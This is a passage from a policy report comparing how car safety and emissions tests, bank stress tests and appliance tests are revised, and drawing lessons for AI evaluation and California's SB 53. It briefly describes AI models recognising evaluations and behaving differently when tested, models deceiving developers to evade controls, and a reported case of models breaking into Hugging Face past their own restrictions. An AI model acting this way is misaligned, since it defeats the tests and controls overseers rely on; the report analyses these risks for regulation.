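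Under the previous protocols, in force from 2023 to 2025, star ratings did little to separate the best cars. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports that 118 of the 166 cars tested under them got the maximum five stars, 41 got four and seven got three. However, the share with five stars did not rise over the three years, going from 14 of 17 cars in 2023 to 28 of 41 in 2024 and 76 of 108 in 2025. The percentage scores behind the stars still separated the best cars, as Euro NCAP (2025) pointed out when 18 of 23 models in one batch got five stars.

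A drawback of announcing a revision in advance is that companies may rush to act before it takes effect. Euro NCAP tested a record number of cars in 2025 and attributes this partly to the coming tighter rules, so some manufacturers may have hurried to get a rating under the old ones. Developers might likewise bring their releases forward if an AI regulator announced a harder test for next spring.

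The first results under the new protocols came out in July 2026. The first two cars, BMW's iX3 and Zeekr's 7GT, both got the top rating of five stars, but Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) gives them only 73% and 79% for safe driving. On 2,000-kilometre road trips, the BMW's display showed speed-limit changes correctly in 86% of cases and the Zeekr's in 79%. Even five-star cars can therefore still score higher on the new tests.

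### How the Fiat Punto lost its stars

The Fiat Punto shows how much a rating depends on the test's date. In 2005 it got five stars for protecting adults and three for protecting children, according to Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating*. Fiat was still selling the car in December 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars. The Courier's *Fiat Punto becomes first car to score zero star safety rating* says the company had made no major revisions to it.

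Euro NCAP's *FIAT Punto* (2017) lists scores of 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children and 52% for pedestrians. Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017) explains that these scores were enough for at least two stars. But the car scored 0% for safety technology, because its only standard feature in that category was a seatbelt reminder for the driver. It therefore got no stars, since a car needs a minimum score in every category to get even one.

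The Punto's fall from five stars to none therefore exaggerates how badly the car protected people in a crash, because the drop mostly reflects a category that the 2005 rating did not include. AI testers have the same difficulty comparing scores from different versions of a test suite, as METR found when it revised its time-horizon tasks.

### A weakness that existing crash tests had missed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its moderate-overlap test, which dates from 1995, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 virtually every model earned a good rating, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner strikes something, made up about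 a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars. The impact often misses the strong, energy-absorbing rails along the front of the car, so the force can drive the front wheel into the footwell.

IIHS developed a small overlap frontal crash test and adopted it in 2012. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) describes 16 trial crashes with three midsize models. In the adopted test, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Engineers rate how far the structure pushes into the cabin, how likely an injury is, given the driver dummy's readings, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

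IIHS began its new frontal crash test with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, because these usually get new safety features early. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned good ratings. The Infiniti G was rated acceptable, four cars marginal, and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. In Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*, Adrian Lund, then the institute's president, said that most manufacturers designed their cars "to ace" the existing tests.

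Carmakers then redesigned their cars for the new test. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, compared eight models before and after redesign. Every manufacturer had reinforced the cabin, and some had added structures that push the car sideways off the barrier. After these changes, the structure intruded 6 to 45 centimetres less into the cabin. In three cases, however, the risk of injury rose because the belts and airbags did not suit the way the redesigned car moved.

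Many of the improvements were on the driver's side, where IIHS ran the test. In 2016 it crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, because its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so this was not simply gaming, but it shows how closely a design can follow a test. IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, and Gardner Web's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reports that ten of 13 midsize sedans earned good ratings.

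Designing for the small-overlap test seems to have saved lives. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. The comparison adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, though careful drivers may prefer better-rated cars. Federal records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the comparison covers all frontal crashes. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

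IIHS has updated or dropped several tests after virtually every new model began to earn a good rating on them. It stopped its roof-strength test in 2022, after the federal government adopted similar standards. But some tests stayed useful for a long time. IIHS (2026) estimates that its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The moderate-overlap test, which IIHS did not update until 2022, accounts for most of the lives saved by the frontal tests. IIHS attributes the whole rise in good ratings to its tests, though some of that rise would probably have happened anyway.

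### An emissions test from the 1990s

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was the official European test of a car's fuel consumption and emissions. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows* says the test lasted just 20 minutes. Governments last amended it in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Union set mandatory limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them, so manufacturers could now save money by doing well on the old test.

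The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, compared the official results with what cars emitted on the road. The figures below come from *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019). The road estimates draw on records German drivers entered on a fuel-tracking website.

| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimate on the road (g/km) | Gap |
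|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, but emissions on the road fell by only about 19. The gap between the two grew faster after the limits took effect. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but Tietge and colleagues found the same trend in 15 sources from eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. From the combined data, they estimated that the gap grew from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017.

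Much of the gap came from how manufacturers prepared cars for the test. Laboratories set the rollers using values for how strongly air and tyres slow the car down. Manufacturers supplied these values themselves, and independent testers measured higher resistance. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that the resistance values account for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory account for more than half. The estimates come from different studies, so they cannot simply be added together. New technology played a smaller part. Air conditioning uses fuel on the road but stayed off during the test, while systems that switch off the engine when the car is standing still saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic.

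The gap usually jumped when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which also suggests that engineers were designing for the test. The gap stopped growing after 2015, for which Tietge and colleagues offer several possible reasons: manufacturers had met their 2015 targets early, there may have been few loopholes left to exploit, and buyers were turning away from diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

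By then the average buyer was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied. Many governments based car taxes on those figures, so 11 European countries together lost roughly €10 billion in revenue in 2016. The test also put honest manufacturers at a disadvantage, because a rival with less realistic figures could meet its target more cheaply.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

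Most of this tuning used leeway in the rules. But Volkswagen broke the law, and its case involved nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rather than CO₂.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads, mainly in California. Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, a gas analyser that sampled its exhaust during the drive. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

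The researchers did not know why. When California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. The Californian regulator then tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, found little improvement, and widened its tests to find the cause. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its cars recognised official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The full emissions controls worked only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

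The cars had been on the American market since the 2009 model year, so the official tests had missed the software for years. This happened even though, according to Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, independent testing of cars already on the road had long been standard practice in the United States and had kept the fuel-consumption gap much smaller there than in Europe.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to behave differently during a test, whereas an AI model may learn to do so without anybody intending it. In both cases, a harder test would not help much if the car or model could still recognise that it was being tested. The West Virginia researchers found the problem because they measured the cars in ordinary use. This is an argument for comparing AI models' test results with what the models do once people are using them.

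### New tests and a gap that moved

In September 2017 Europe began to replace the NEDC with another laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which became mandatory for all new cars a year later. The ICCT expected the new test to cut the gap roughly in half. Its European head, Peter Mock, warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that new loopholes in the test could let the gap grow again.

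The gap shrank by more than he expected and then grew. For cars registered in 2018, ICCT (2024) puts the gap at 7.7% under the new test and 32.7% under the old one. By 2022 the figure under the new test had reached 14.1%. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a later ICCT analysis by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), uses data from the same German website but puts the gap at only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

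Better data come from the fuel meters that all new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars. For cars with ordinary engines, including hybrids that don't plug in, the gap rose only from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. For plug-in hybrids it rose from 265% to 401%. At the 2023 average, a plug-in hybrid officially rated at 30 grams per kilometre would emit about 150 on the road.

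The main reason is that the WLTP assumes drivers run plug-in hybrids on electricity much more than they do. Better laboratory measurements cannot correct this assumption. The EU plans to adjust the assumed share of electric driving in 2027, and Díaz and colleagues recommend reviewing it regularly.

A gap between official and on-road emissions that is small for most cars can still distort the average for all new cars. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28%, while the average on the road fell by an estimated 15%. Excluding battery-electric cars, the official average fell by 16% and the estimated on-road average by 1%.

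The EU also added an on-road test, Real Driving Emissions, for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Testers use the same kind of portable equipment as the West Virginia researchers. The rules include a tolerance for the equipment's measurement error, which was initially larger to give manufacturers time to adapt. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. This factor later fell to 1.43 and then to 1.1. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the on-road limit was therefore 168 milligrams, then about 114, then 88. The on-road test sets no limit for CO₂, so it does not address the CO₂ emissions of plug-in hybrids.

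The fuel meters may turn out to matter more than the new laboratory test. The European Environment Agency has published results from about 9.9 million cars and vans, and the European Commission uses such data to check each year whether official figures are still realistic. Under the NEDC, the Commission depended largely on outsiders such as the ICCT for this check. It also has to assess whether, from 2030, it can adjust manufacturers' official figures to make up for a growing gap between those figures and real-world use. AI regulators have nothing comparable, because nobody has a simple measure of how much harm a model has helped people do.

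### How far the car cases apply to AI

The contrast between the two kinds of test supports regular revision, but the tests differ in more than how often they were revised. A poor Euro NCAP rating reduces a manufacturer's sales, while poor results on the emissions test could bring penalties, so some of the extra tuning to the NEDC may come from the higher stakes rather than the test's age. The plug-in hybrids also show that a new test can be badly wrong from the start.

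Whether tuning does harm depends on how closely the test resembles the danger. Strengthening a cabin to pass a crash test also protects drivers who hit trees, but reporting low air resistance improves a car's emissions figure without reducing the fuel it burns. Written exams for AI models are more like the emissions test, because a developer can raise the score by training on the questions. A cyber range is closer to the crash test, since a model has to break into the network to do well.

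Euro NCAP and IIHS, which are not regulators, kept their tests informative, while governments were responsible for the test that was not revised. This is evidence against the claim that a regulator must write its own tests, but not against the need for permanent test writers, which both organisations have. IIHS received $600 million from insurers between 1999 and 2024, or about $23 million a year, more than twice what the American AI testing centre, CAISI, got in 2026. Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt, so they have good reason to pay for tests that find faults. An outside body that writes AI tests would need funders with a similar interest.

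But private ratings cannot take a car off the market. The Punto was still selling strongly in Italy when it lost its stars. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, argues in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation, and wants the Commission to model its next safety rules on the 2026 protocols. The Volkswagen case also required regulators with legal powers and their own engineers. Outsiders found the high emissions, but the Californian engineers designed the follow-up tests that helped force an admission. A regulator that leaves routine tests to others may still need people who can devise a new one when the results look wrong.

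Car testers also have more time than AI testers. Top Gear's *Watch the Fiat Punto score zero NCAP stars* says most cars go six or seven years between complete replacements, so Euro NCAP's cycle is about half a car model's life. Euro NCAP took three years and eight months to get from its roadmap, in November 2022, to the first results under the 2026 protocols. AI testers on the same schedule would have started planning before OpenAI released GPT-4.

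The physics of a crash does not change, so hitting a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour tests a car's structure the same way today as it did in 2012. IIHS could also write its small-overlap test by studying past crashes. AI models keep changing, and their testers have few records of past harm to study.

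## Bank stress tests and appliance tests

Euro NCAP rewrites its tests every three years, but carmakers don't have to pass them. Two American regulators write tests that have legal force. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, designs a new hypothetical recession every year to test large banks. The Department of Energy must review its energy test for each kind of household appliance at least once every seven years.

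### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required the Federal Reserve to test regularly whether large banks could absorb the losses of a severe recession. The biggest banks are tested every year, and most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets are tested every other year. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario and calculates how it would affect each bank.

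The scenario gives quarterly values for 28 economic variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Banks that trade heavily in securities also face a sudden market shock. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models that combine the scenario with data from the banks' own reports. Some estimate losses on loans, for example from credit-card customers who stop paying when unemployment rises. Others estimate trading losses, income and costs over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve assumes that a bank's balance sheet does not shrink, so a bank cannot pass by cutting its lending in the recession.

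The main result is a capital ratio. This is the bank's common equity, essentially its shareholders' money, divided by its assets, which regulators weight by risk. The largest projected fall in the ratio determines the bank's stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall + four quarters of dividends)

The buffer is added to a minimum ratio of 4.5%, and the most important banks face a further surcharge. Suppose a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the stress test, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of its weighted assets. The buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.6%, so the bank needs a ratio of 8.1% before any surcharge. If its weighted assets are $500 billion, it needs $40.5 billion of capital, and each tenth of a percentage point in the buffer changes that amount by $500 million.

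The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve estimated how proposed new models would have changed the 2025 stress test result. The old models put the combined fall in the banks' capital ratio at 1.7 percentage points. New revenue models would have added 0.8 points to that fall, and new credit models would have removed 0.5. The changes mostly cancelled out, but any one of them could have cost or saved banks billions of dollars.

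### A new scenario every year

The table compares two recent scenarios, using figures from the Federal Reserve (2026).

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
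| Ten-year government bond yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

In the 2026 scenario, the 32 banks lost $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

The scenario changes partly because the economy changes, and partly because the Federal Reserve wants a harsher test in good times, when banks can most easily build up capital. Formulas determine much of the change. A formula proposed in 2025 sets the fall in share prices at 50% plus half of the previous year's rise, with the addition capped at ten percentage points. A 16% rise therefore produces a 58% fall, the figure in the 2026 scenario. The Federal Reserve can also add a risk that seems unusually high at the time.

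An AI regulator could adopt a similar formula, for instance by requiring each new edition of a test to be hard enough that the best current model fails at least 70% of the tasks. The test would then get harder as models improved, but somebody would still have to write the tasks.

A test that is revised every year can still miss a risk. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that interest rates always fall in the main scenario, so the test misses a recession in which inflation keeps them high. The test counts the extra income that banks earn from high rates, but only part of the value that their bonds lose. The institute thinks this helps to explain why the projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The market shock did include sharply rising rates in 2026, but it affects only the trading business of certain banks.

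### The case for secrecy

The Federal Reserve has long published each scenario before running the test, but until 2025 it did not publish the full models. In 2019 it released some key equations and the loss rates for sample groups of loans, which was not enough for a bank to calculate its own result.

The Federal Reserve (2019) worried that banks with access to the full models could change their business in ways that improved their test results without reducing their risks. If they all moved into the assets for which the models projected the smallest losses, a fall in the value of those assets would hurt them all at once. Banks might also copy the official models instead of learning to measure their own risks.

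Banks replied that they could not plan for, or correct, a calculation they could not see. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make the test more transparent, and banking groups sued it the same month. They argued that models and scenarios that determine a binding requirement are rules, and that federal agencies have to publish proposed rules for comment. Hintze (2026) reports that they also blamed the opaque models for volatile results. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of this. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her as disappointed that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

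There is little direct evidence that banks tune themselves to the test. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2019 that they "could conceivably" do so, but gave no examples. Secrecy may not have hidden much. Glasserman and Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015) that the losses projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could learn a good deal about its next result from its last one.

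Opponents of disclosure cite an older test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies. Their regulator published the whole model in a regulation in 2001, and one commenter on the 2019 policy said that full disclosure had made the test ineffective. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, puts more of the blame on the regulator's failure to update the model. The regulator never re-estimated it on newer mortgages, and the test's scenario for house prices was too mild. Both companies were still passing in 2008, the year the government took control of them. The case is better evidence against leaving a published test unchanged than against publishing one.

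Whether tuning does harm also depends on how accurate the model is. A bank that sells a loan because the model predicts heavy losses on it becomes safer if the prediction is right. If the model is wrong, the bank may only have moved its risk to where the test doesn't measure it, much as carmakers improved their emissions figures without reducing emissions on the road.

### Opening the test to comment

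In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to propose the changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). It published the equations and coefficients of its models and proposed to do so every year. It would also take comments on each year's scenario and on any material change to a model. A change is material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. The staff can make smaller changes without asking for comments first.

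Under the proposed timetable, the scenario comes out around 15 October, the public has at least 30 days to comment, and the final version follows by 15 February. The test uses each bank's balance sheet from 30 September, so a bank cannot improve its result by rearranging its loans after reading the scenario. An AI regulator could likewise take a fixed copy of a model before showing anybody the new tasks. The developer could then inspect and dispute the tasks but could not train that copy on them. However, the regulator would need new tasks for the next model, and publishing tasks about weapons would be dangerous.

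Public comment has already slowed the Federal Reserve. It planned to use its new models in the 2026 test, but it was still studying the comments, so it used largely the old models. It also froze every bank's capital buffer until 2027, and the 2026 results therefore had no effect on capital requirements. This means a model proposed in October 2025 will first affect those requirements in 2027. Aiken and colleagues had warned that consultation could delay changes while risks built up in areas that the test treated lightly. Later changes may be faster, because this time the public had the complete set of models to examine.

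*Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two provisions of the final framework came from the comments. The comments made less difference to the 2026 scenarios, which *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes as substantially similar to the proposed ones.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms, again by 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests. It expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official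 now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would have the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

Averaging slows the response to bad news. If a bank's projected fall goes from two points to four, only three count in the first year. An AI regulator that averaged a new model's score with its predecessor's would understate the sudden jumps it most needs to notice.

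### Seven years for an air conditioner

The Department of Energy's tests measure how much energy or water a product uses, and minimum efficiency standards and shop labels depend on them. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, as Congress amended it in 2007, requires the department to review every test at least once every seven years, then either revise it or publish a decision that it needs no revision. The act requires the tests to reflect average use and not be unduly burdensome to carry out, but it does not prescribe the details of most of them.

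A revision usually starts with a public request for information. The department then proposes a test, takes comments for at least 60 days and issues a final rule. After another 180 days, manufacturers have to base their efficiency claims on the new test. Anyone harmed by the rule has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

Updating a test can take years, as it did for room air conditioners. Under the version from January 2011, laboratories measured a unit running at full power with the outdoor air at 95°F. This suited machines whose compressors are either on or off. Newer designs have variable-speed compressors that slow down and save electricity in milder weather, but a test at one high temperature could not measure the saving. The next review was due by January 2018. The US Department of Energy asked for information in August 2017, proposed a new test in June 2020 and adopted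 it in March 2021, three years after the deadline.

LG got a faster solution for its variable-speed air conditioners. The department can waive a test that gives misleading results for a particular design, and in May 2019 it allowed LG to test its units at four outdoor temperatures. The department later adopted a similar method for all manufacturers. But a manufacturer asks for a waiver when the old test makes its product look worse than it is. An AI developer would have no reason to report that an old test made its model look too safe, so the regulator or an outsider would have to be able to start the process.

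The department has often missed its deadlines. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for setting efficiency standards, some by as much as 15 years. Standards need more economic analysis than tests do, so that record may overstate the delay in revising a test. Still, outsiders can go to court to enforce a deadline. States and environmental groups sued in 2020 over overdue standards for 25 kinds of product, and two years later the department agreed to a timetable for 20. Nobody could bring such a case over the American cyber benchmark, because the president's order sets no deadline for revising it.

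### How the two systems compare

| | Bank stress test | Appliance energy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | new scenario every year | review at least every seven years |
| Who does the work | Federal Reserve staff build the models and run the test | the department writes the tests, with help from contractors and industry standards; manufacturers run them |
| Legal steps | at least 30 days of comment on a scenario, about four months in all; longer for a material change to a model | proposal, at least 60 days of comment, final rule, 180 days before use |
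| Openness | scenarios public; full models public since 2025 | whole test public |

If the time horizons that METR measures double every 3.6 months, they double about once in the time the Federal Reserve takes to settle a stress-test scenario. They would have doubled twelve times in the time the Department of Energy took to revise its air-conditioner test.

The Federal Reserve needs a large permanent staff to work at this speed. The memo by Aiken and colleagues alone lists 33 people, 11 of them from the legal division. An AI regulator would probably need lawyers too if its tests had legal force. AISI, by contrast, can change a test without consulting the companies because no company's legal duties depend on the score.

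### A law that fixes the method and leaves the test open

The Federal Reserve can write a new scenario every year because no law contains the scenario. Congress required a stress test and stated its purpose. Regulations and policy statements set out who takes part, how the Federal Reserve designs a scenario and when it must publish one. The scenario itself, including the unemployment rate and share prices, comes in a separate annual document. In 2025 the Federal Reserve asked the public whether it should also write its stress test models into its regulations, and the history of the Fannie Mae test is a strong reason not to.

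An AI law could follow the same pattern. The statute would specify which models need testing, for which dangers, and what a sound test requires, such as a human baseline and a check for leaked answers. It would also specify when the regulator must replace a test. Because nobody knows how fast models will improve, the deadline could depend on scores rather than a fixed schedule, for example 90 days after three developers' models have scored above 90%. The regulator would issue the tasks separately and could change them without a new law or a full rule-making.

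Only some changes to a test would need public comment, and the regulator could adapt the Federal Reserve's definition of a material change to decide which. Before replacing some of the test's tasks, it could run several older models on both the old and new versions. It could switch immediately if the results barely changed, but would have to ask for comments if they changed a lot or if the new tasks measured a different ability.

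Under energy law, if a new appliance test changes the measured efficiency of products, the department runs it on a sample of products that only just meet the old standard, and their average result becomes the new standard. This keeps a revised test from tightening or loosening the standard by accident. METR's revised suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and a similar rule would have raised a legal threshold along with it. An AI regulator could set the new threshold by running the new tasks on models that scored close to the old one, as long as it still had access to those models.

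Even a four-month process would be too slow if a model suddenly showed a dangerous ability that no approved test measured. American agencies can sometimes skip advance comment for "good cause", but courts interpret the exception narrowly. A statute could explicitly let the regulator use a new test at once, but require it to take comments afterwards and to drop the test after six months if it had not answered them. The developer could ask the regulator to reconsider in the meantime, as banks can with their capital buffers, and could challenge the final decision in court.

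The law could also base the amount of procedure a test needs on how the regulator uses the result. An untried test may be good enough for asking a developer questions, warning hospitals or ordering a closer examination. Before the regulator blocks a release or imposes a fine, the developer should have a chance to challenge the test. Appel's proposal for banks relies on much the same distinction, since a test that sets no capital requirement can change whenever supervisors see a new risk.

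## California's law and other rules that need no government-written test

California regulates the developers of frontier models without writing any tests, unlike the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy, which write the tests their rules depend on. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, do what they have published, and report certain accidents.

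There is a strong case for regulating this way. Developers can test a model while they are still training it, they employ many of the people who can write hard tasks, and they can replace an outdated test suite without anyone's permission. A duty to report accidents doesn't go out of date the way a test such as AISI's Zero Energy range does. A legal pass mark also gives companies a number to aim at. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, warn that organisations end up improving a metric instead of what it is meant to measure. They think AI makes this especially hard to avoid, partly because models can detect an evaluation and work out its purpose. Developers have less reason to tune a model to a government score if no such score decides what happens to the model.

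### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. A covered developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

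A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what would make it revise the framework. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

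When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries can cover research models that a company never releases, which the federal testing framework may miss.

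Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
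- a model's deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself until somebody gets hurt.

The act also forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer on another team must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

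Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large, whereas the European maximum is 3%.

### The first year

Carnegie's assessment of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes its title from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the principles behind SB 53. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues defend this as a way to learn about a fast-changing technology before setting fixed rules that may prove ineffective. They call the act a critical first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks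 and incident reporting.

However, Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first two are part of verification, so after a year the state was better equipped to trust companies than to check them.

The summer's break-ins exposed a gap in the incident rule. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the OpenAI case and that the act's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The definitions suggest why the case wasn't covered, since nobody died or was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, because the models got round OpenAI's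 own restrictions, but it applies only if the developer is deceived and catastrophic risk materially increases.

A reporting rule can have coverage gaps just as a test suite can. Its drafters have to guess what kinds of accident will happen, and in this case they missed one that happened within ten months. A broader definition that includes any unauthorised access by a model to an outsider's systems would be easy to write, but it would also produce more reports to sort through.

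Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The act exempts the reports from public-records law, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest.

### The tests inside SB 53

SB 53 depends on tests, although California does not write them. A developer cannot tell whether its model has dangerous capabilities without measuring them, and the act lets the developer choose how to do so.

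Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test models on 300 chemistry questions from 2023 and to treat a model as dangerous only if it scores above 98%. Its new model scores 96%, so the developer publishes the score and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The developer has probably complied, because it ran the test it promised and reported the result truthfully. The attorney general could argue that the conclusion misleads the public, but the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To win, the state would need witnesses who could show that no competent tester still relied on those questions. In Europe, the age of the questions would be enough for a complaint, because developers there must use state-of-the-art methods.

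SB 53 also makes vague promises safer than exact ones, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises new biology tasks every six months risks a penalty if it is late, but it would face little risk if it promised only to "review its methods regularly". Singer and colleagues say California is now deciding, among other things, how detailed a framework should be.

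### Private evaluators

A government can also leave the testing to private evaluators and supervise them. Legislators considered this for SB 53, but to reduce opposition they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that return to the idea without requiring audits.

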